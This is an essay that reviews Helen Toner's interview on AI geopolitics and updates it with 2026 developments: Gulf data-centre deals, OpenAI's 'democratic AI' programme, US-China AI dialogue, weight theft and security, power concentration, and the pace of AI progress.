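OpenAI's recent work in Abu Dhabi fits this description. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements there in November 2026, covering uses from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund. Such projects depend much more on engineers who understand the customer's work than on a 5 GW campus.

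A popular AI service needs a lot of chips to answer its users, but cheap power and quick permits are better reasons to put them in the Gulf than being near those users. The Commerce Department argued that a campus in Abu Dhabi could serve nearly half the world's population with little delay. However, the network delay from a more distant data centre is only a fraction of a second, while a model often takes several seconds to write an answer.

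Toner made a similar distinction about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wiblin doubted that they would give the US much influence, because foreigners could retrain an American model with whatever values they liked. Toner replied that users of open models tend to stay in contact with the developers and with one another. She supports the ATOM Project, a campaign for better American open models, and thinks American companies should release models about as good as the best open models from other countries. But she would keep the most advanced models closed for perhaps six to 18 months, so that developers can test them and add safeguards while they can still withdraw them.

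### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

On 7 May 2025, about a week before the campus announcement, OpenAI launched a programme to help other countries build AI infrastructure and "spread democratic AI", which it defined as AI developed and used in ways that protect long-standing democratic principles. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

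The UAE was an awkward early partner for such a programme. Toner recalled that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, gave it about 18 out of 100. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI was being cynical in presenting the Emirati deal as a win for democracy, she said, "It certainly looks cynical to me." She noted that the company had carefully avoided calling the UAE a democracy.

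Toner could think of two ways in which the phrase might make sense. The first was that access to AI might help ordinary people. For instance, if OpenAI offered ChatGPT freely in a country that restricts speech and information, people could use it to learn things their government would rather they did not know. But she saw no sign that this was part of the deal. She recalled that when a journalist who had lived in the UAE asked an OpenAI executive whether ChatGPT would follow the country's limits on what the media can say, the answer amounted to "we'll see".

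OpenAI's later agreements do little to support this reading. They involve the Abu Dhabi government, state investment institutions and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. These projects may improve public services, but they give new tools to institutions that citizens cannot vote out.

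The other possibility is that American AI is inherently more democratic than Chinese AI, so anything that helps America compete with China is good for democracy. Toner thought OpenAI was mainly trying to persuade people of this. The argument could hold for a data centre under full American control. But if the deal instead strengthens the Emirati government, she asked, why is that better than strengthening China's?

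OpenAI could answer that even a restricted version of ChatGPT would tell Emirati users more than a model built to satisfy Beijing's censors. Whether it would depends on how firmly OpenAI resists the host government. Hendrix quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned that partnerships with governments make it harder to protect human rights against government demands, a problem that technology companies have struggled with for two decades.

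### The Iran war and the data centres running so far

The two dangers Toner described did not include an attack on the data centres. In February 2026 the US and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces. In March the Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

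Like a military base, an important American data centre in the Gulf is a target for America's enemies, and it is much harder to defend than to damage. Toner did not discuss this risk.

The Straits Times reports, citing people who spoke to Reuters, that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across several sites. They are considering air defences, underground halls and, for military and other sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Builders would finish the first gigawatt at the original site, with extra protection. G42 said work was going as planned. The war also strengthened the UAE's case for chips, since the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran when the department relaxed the rules.

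Construction has continued, but little of the planned capacity is running. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, enough for about 64,000 chips at Humain's ratio of chips to power, was due in 2026. In mid-November it was still "supposed to be live this year", according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). Electricity may become a constraint even in the Gulf. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

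In Saudi Arabia, Humain is already serving customers with AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It planned to start installing the Nvidia chips for its 84 MW expansion in the last quarter of 2026. An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The expansion is less than 1.5% of the capacity Humain says it will build.

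A lack of money and demand may hold Humain back more than American export rules. The company is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and preparing to sell shares to the public while the Saudi government restrains spending. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that the company could struggle to find enough customers.

### Whether AGI could come from the Gulf first

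Wiblin asked whether a Gulf state with huge amounts of compute and cash could build AGI before the US or China. Toner thought this was possible but wouldn't bet on it, and considered it more likely in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. She said the Emirati government is, by all accounts, already AGI-pilled. It can offer engineers high pay and a comfortable life, which becomes more attractive as the US turns skilled immigrants away. But she expected the Gulf states to struggle to mount a competitive effort within a couple of years.

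The slow start at Stargate UAE supports Toner's caution about the near term. An American company could train the first AGI in Abu Dhabi, but the Emirati government would not necessarily control it. Gulf states could also gain influence by owning part of the company that builds AGI, wherever it does so. In November 2026, Lee reported that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

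## The race, the talks and the futures Toner expects

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner readily said that the US and China are competing on AI, but she thought it far from clear that they are in a race to AGI, which much of the argument over chips and data centres assumes. A race has a finish line and coming second is worth nothing, whereas competition between countries can go on indefinitely and a country that is slightly behind still gets most of the benefits.

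### What would make it a race

Toner said that people who talk about an AI race often see the finish line as the first AI that can improve itself or build its own successors. Suppose two developers are six months apart. If both progress steadily, the second reaches every milestone six months after the first. But if the leader builds an AI that triples the speed of its research, then by the time its rival builds a similar AI six months later, the leader has done work that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. If each new model also speeds up work on the next one, the gap keeps widening and the rival may never close it.

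Self-improvement alone would not guarantee this outcome. Research might speed up for a while and then stall for lack of chips, or the rival might copy the model. The leader would also have to turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage, such as military dominance, before the rival got its own self-improving AI.

Toner thought AI might instead improve steadily and spread through many applications, like electricity, a comparison she had made in 2019. She did not rule out a race, but she objected that people treat a winner-take-all contest as obvious when "the shape of the competition is actually pretty unclear", and that this makes some risky decisions look obviously right. Cutting three months of safety testing, for example, might make sense if second place is worthless, but it is much harder to defend if coming second means losing some customers and influence.

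### What China's leaders want

It is also unclear how far China's government is trying to win such a race. Shortly before the interview, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, published separate op-eds. Toner summarised both as arguing that the US was wrongly fixated on AGI while China sensibly concentrated on putting AI to use. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of CSET's most senior China researchers, replied in a post that China is pursuing AGI as well as putting AI to use.

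The practical side of China's policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which promotes AI in sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare. The plan's main guidelines, which the government published in August 2025, target over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

The evidence on AGI is harder to interpret, partly because Chinese uses the same term, 通用人工智能, for both AGI and "general-purpose AI", a more mundane term for systems with many uses. A Chinese official who calls for progress in 通用人工智能 may want a machine that matches human intellect or just a more versatile chatbot. However, Toner noted that Chinese sources sometimes write "AGI" in English letters and sometimes discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

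She thought China was clearly pursuing both applications and AGI, but doubted that its leaders were AGI-pilled. The best discussion she had seen was a ChinaTalk debate between a believer and a sceptic, and she leaned towards the sceptic. She saw leading Chinese companies differently, and called DeepSeek "very AGI-pilled". She did not think the US government was AGI-pilled either, and said there could be good reasons for that.

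China later limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips, which supports her reading. If the Chinese government had been convinced that AGI was a few years away and that computing power would decide who got it, it would probably have let its companies buy every H200 the US offered. But China's leaders can change their minds, and American officials who keep describing AI as a race may help persuade them.

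### If China stole the model

Wiblin asked whether the US was on track to stop China from taking the weights of its best models at the last minute. Toner said it was not, because keeping a sophisticated government out of any digital system is extremely hard. She mentioned the security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, has defined for AI developers. They range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and Toner thought reaching the highest level would take an enormous effort.

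Toner's best hope was that China might not bother to steal the secret models. If its leaders think freely available models are nearly as good, they have little to gain from theft. Wiblin saw a contradiction between racing to build something first and expecting the other side not to think it worth stealing. Toner replied that she had never accepted that it was a race.

The possibility of theft weakens the case for taking risks to build advanced AI first. If China can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, the US may have accepted the danger of moving fast for a lead of only a few weeks. Toner did not think this argument was conclusive, because China would still need chips to run the stolen model. AI that can do research is more useful to a country that can run more copies of it, and a country with a tenth of the computing power can run roughly a tenth as many. Toner pointed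 to *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress in which China steals a leading model but improves it more slowly because it has less computing power. She added that the scenario depends on many assumptions about how progress works.

If this is right, the danger of theft is a better argument for chip controls and security than for speed. Chip controls limit what a thief can do with stolen model weights, and a slower pace leaves more time to improve security. Toner wanted much better security even if it could not keep China out, because it could still keep out North Korea, a terrorist group, or a disaffected young person hacking with the help of a future chatbot.

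Better security for weights would not, however, stop the mass questioning of American models that the White House accused Moonshot of.

### Why the governments were "barely talking"

Wiblin was surprised that Washington and Beijing were not negotiating over such a dangerous technology. Toner agreed that there was very little discussion, especially in official talks between governments, known as "track one". The first obstacle she named was that neither government had settled whether AGI was possible, whether it was close or whether it would be bad. AI companies and safety researchers had strong views on these questions, but she called those views still fairly insular.

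She also said that the US usually wants talks more than China does, so China can withhold them as a bargaining chip. Toner recalled that basically all talks stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In fact, China cancelled or suspended eight specific channels, including meetings of military commanders and climate talks. American officials are reluctant to make concessions to resume talks that are meant to benefit both sides.

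Experience had made American diplomats sceptical too. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Toner said the consensus was that China stopped for only a few months. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries, and American officials said China had broken its promise. The diplomats had good reason for distrust, though the hacking may have stayed low for longer than Toner suggested.

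Her last example was the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent some of its best AI policy specialists. By Toner's account, China sent diplomats who specialised in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America did lead the Chinese side, though officials from technology and planning ministries also attended. Toner suspected that China wanted the prestige of bilateral AI talks more than it wanted to reduce risks.

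The United States and China reached a limited agreement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The talks in 2026

Official contact increased greatly the following year. Trump and Xi agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That insight would be useful even if Beijing took part mainly for the prestige.

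The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

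Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called it "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so English now has an ambiguity much like the one Toner described in Chinese.

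It is unclear whether the November round took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but in AsiaOne's account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention a separate AI session.

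Even the military understanding is vague. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement is much narrower, and both leave open whether a person must approve each strike or may approve a whole operation in advance. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

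The incident channel has similar gaps. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Public statements also didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese commentary written before the November round, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed much the same questions and added that the two sides first needed a common definition of a "major risk" and rules for when one side fails to report an incident.

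Toner's explanations for the earlier silence still help explain these talks. The two leaders see the danger differently. In Shenzhen, Xi called for joint work on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This time China was publicly asking for more cooperation than the US wanted. Holding the first session within the trade talks made it easier for officials to start, but either side could suspend the AI dialogue over a tariff dispute. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

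### Concentrated power and the hope of gradual progress

When Wiblin asked how to get through the arrival of AGI without a few companies or governments gaining enormous power, Toner said, "I don't really know." She thought the danger was real, mainly because AI is so expensive to develop. For 10 to 15 years, the clearest way to improve AI has been to spend more on computing, and if that continues, only rich companies and governments can stay at the frontier. Strict regulation could have the same effect if small developers cannot afford to comply.

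Some people who fear an AI catastrophe see an advantage in this, because two developers can agree to slow down more easily than ten, and a regulator can watch them more closely. Toner saw the logic but asked what would happen after such a group had avoided catastrophe, since it would then hold an extremely powerful technology. Small groups with that much power have usually been bad for everyone else. She also did not think spreading AI as widely as possible was the answer, and she called her own position the more pessimistic one because she took both dangers seriously.

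Wiblin pointed out that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. Somebody at the high end may accept concentrated power to avoid that catastrophe, while somebody at the low end sees concentrated power as the greater danger. Toner therefore favoured measures that would help in either case, such as requiring AI companies to disclose more, hiring technical experts into government, and funding research into how AI systems work. Taxes and antitrust law could spread the gains from AI but would not make the systems safe.

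Toner's "best hope" was that AI might develop gradually enough for others to catch up, without risks so severe that only a small group could safely manage them. She said this might happen by luck but did not forecast it. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3's short lag suggests that followers can still catch up, but very few others could match the spending of the largest American technology companies.

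In Toner's hopeful future, the AI race has no point at which someone wins for good. If followers keep catching up, no company can dominate the world, but the US can't gain a permanent lead over China either. Officials who want AI to give America a decisive victory are therefore hoping for conditions that would also concentrate power.

### Defences before dangerous abilities spread

Toner was much more confident that dangerous abilities will spread. The first model with a new ability takes a lot of computing power, but the amount needed to match it falls quickly as researchers find better methods. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model would take an eighth as much compute after two years and a sixty-fourth after four, and cheaper chips would reduce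 the cost further.

For this reason she argued against applying the idea of nuclear non-proliferation to AI. To keep an ability from spreading, governments would have to restrict ordinary people's chips or monitor what they do with AI, and these measures would have to become more intrusive as the cost fell. She expected determined criminals to get the models anyway.

She instead proposed using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period after people can predict fairly specifically that a dangerous ability will become widely available, but before it does. She thought the world was already in this period for AI that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, such as smallpox. AI that helps experts design worse weapons is a separate problem. She argued that governments and companies should use the time to work on defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and watching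 terrorist groups.

Wiblin objected that defence against engineered pandemics might be so hard that preventing the spread of models was the only option. Toner replied that this would not make prevention work. She conceded that a buffer could be too short, and that the approach addresses people misusing AI, not AI pursuing its own goals.

The length of the buffer now looks like the weakest point. Toner suggested that many groups could copy a leading model two to five years after its release. If downloadable models stay only six to eight months behind, defenders will have much less time, unless they start before the first model has the ability. The gap is probably longer for some skills, including hacking, where government testers found K3 well behind.

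### Factories and armies

Toner chose robotics and advanced manufacturing when asked what CSET might be early to notice next, though CSET had not yet begun work on the subject. If AI succeeds, it could set off an "industrial explosion", a rapid build-out of power stations, data centres, robots and the factories that make them. She thought China was "really well poised" to benefit if this happened. China starts with an advantage, having installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

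Toner thought the US was damaging its own position. Immigrants make up at least 30% to 40% of many groups in the American technology sector and, as she recalled, about half the founders of top start-ups. She considered policies that deter skilled immigrants, along with cuts to science funding, some of the most harmful to American competitiveness. She thought these policies came from factions of the Trump coalition pursuing different aims rather than from a strategy.

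Toner expected armed forces to adopt AI slowly, in a process she called "piecemeal and a slog", although commanders are keen to have it. Military procurement rules suit hardware better than software, and military testing methods do not suit systems that may respond differently to the same input. A CSET case study of one successful project concluded that the project's leaders had to understand technology, military operations and contracting, a rare combination.

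In battle, however, an army that can observe, decide and act faster than its enemy has a large advantage. Toner used this point to question the "AI as normal technology" view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that being faster than humans is useful in only a few fields. Speed also threatens the understanding reached in Shenzhen. Keeping humans in charge is a small disadvantage while AI mostly advises officers, but it could become a serious one if waiting for a person's approval meant losing.

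### Whether progress is speeding up

In September 2025 Toner thought AI progress was not really slowing down, and not obviously speeding up. Many people had found GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model, disappointing. She thought people who first noticed AI with ChatGPT had seen one huge leap and were waiting for another, while those who had followed the field since 2012 saw a steady climb. Companies were also releasing models more often, so each looked like a smaller advance. But she thought it was reasonable to give less weight to the fastest forecasts, because systems as advanced as some people had predicted for the end of 2025 had not appeared.

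At least one basic measure has accelerated since. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

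The acceleration suggests that people should not have dismissed the fastest forecasts, but it began after Toner spoke, so it does not show that she misread the evidence she had. The figures cover one company and one kind of text, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable.

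When AI agents still struggled to book flights reliably, Toner said she would watch for agents that could handle longer and messier tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The task was enormous, but it wasn't messy, because a computer could check the proof.

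None of this settles whether AI has begun to improve itself in the way that would create a finish line. OpenAI said AI could conceivably bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. At a CSET workshop on automating AI research, Toner had watched people with opposing views struggle to find predictions they disagreed on. Those who expected limits could treat fast progress as a sign that AI would reach them sooner, while those who expected an explosion could treat a setback as a bottleneck whose removal would speed up progress even more. Both groups could use the same kind of reasoning to explain METR's result.
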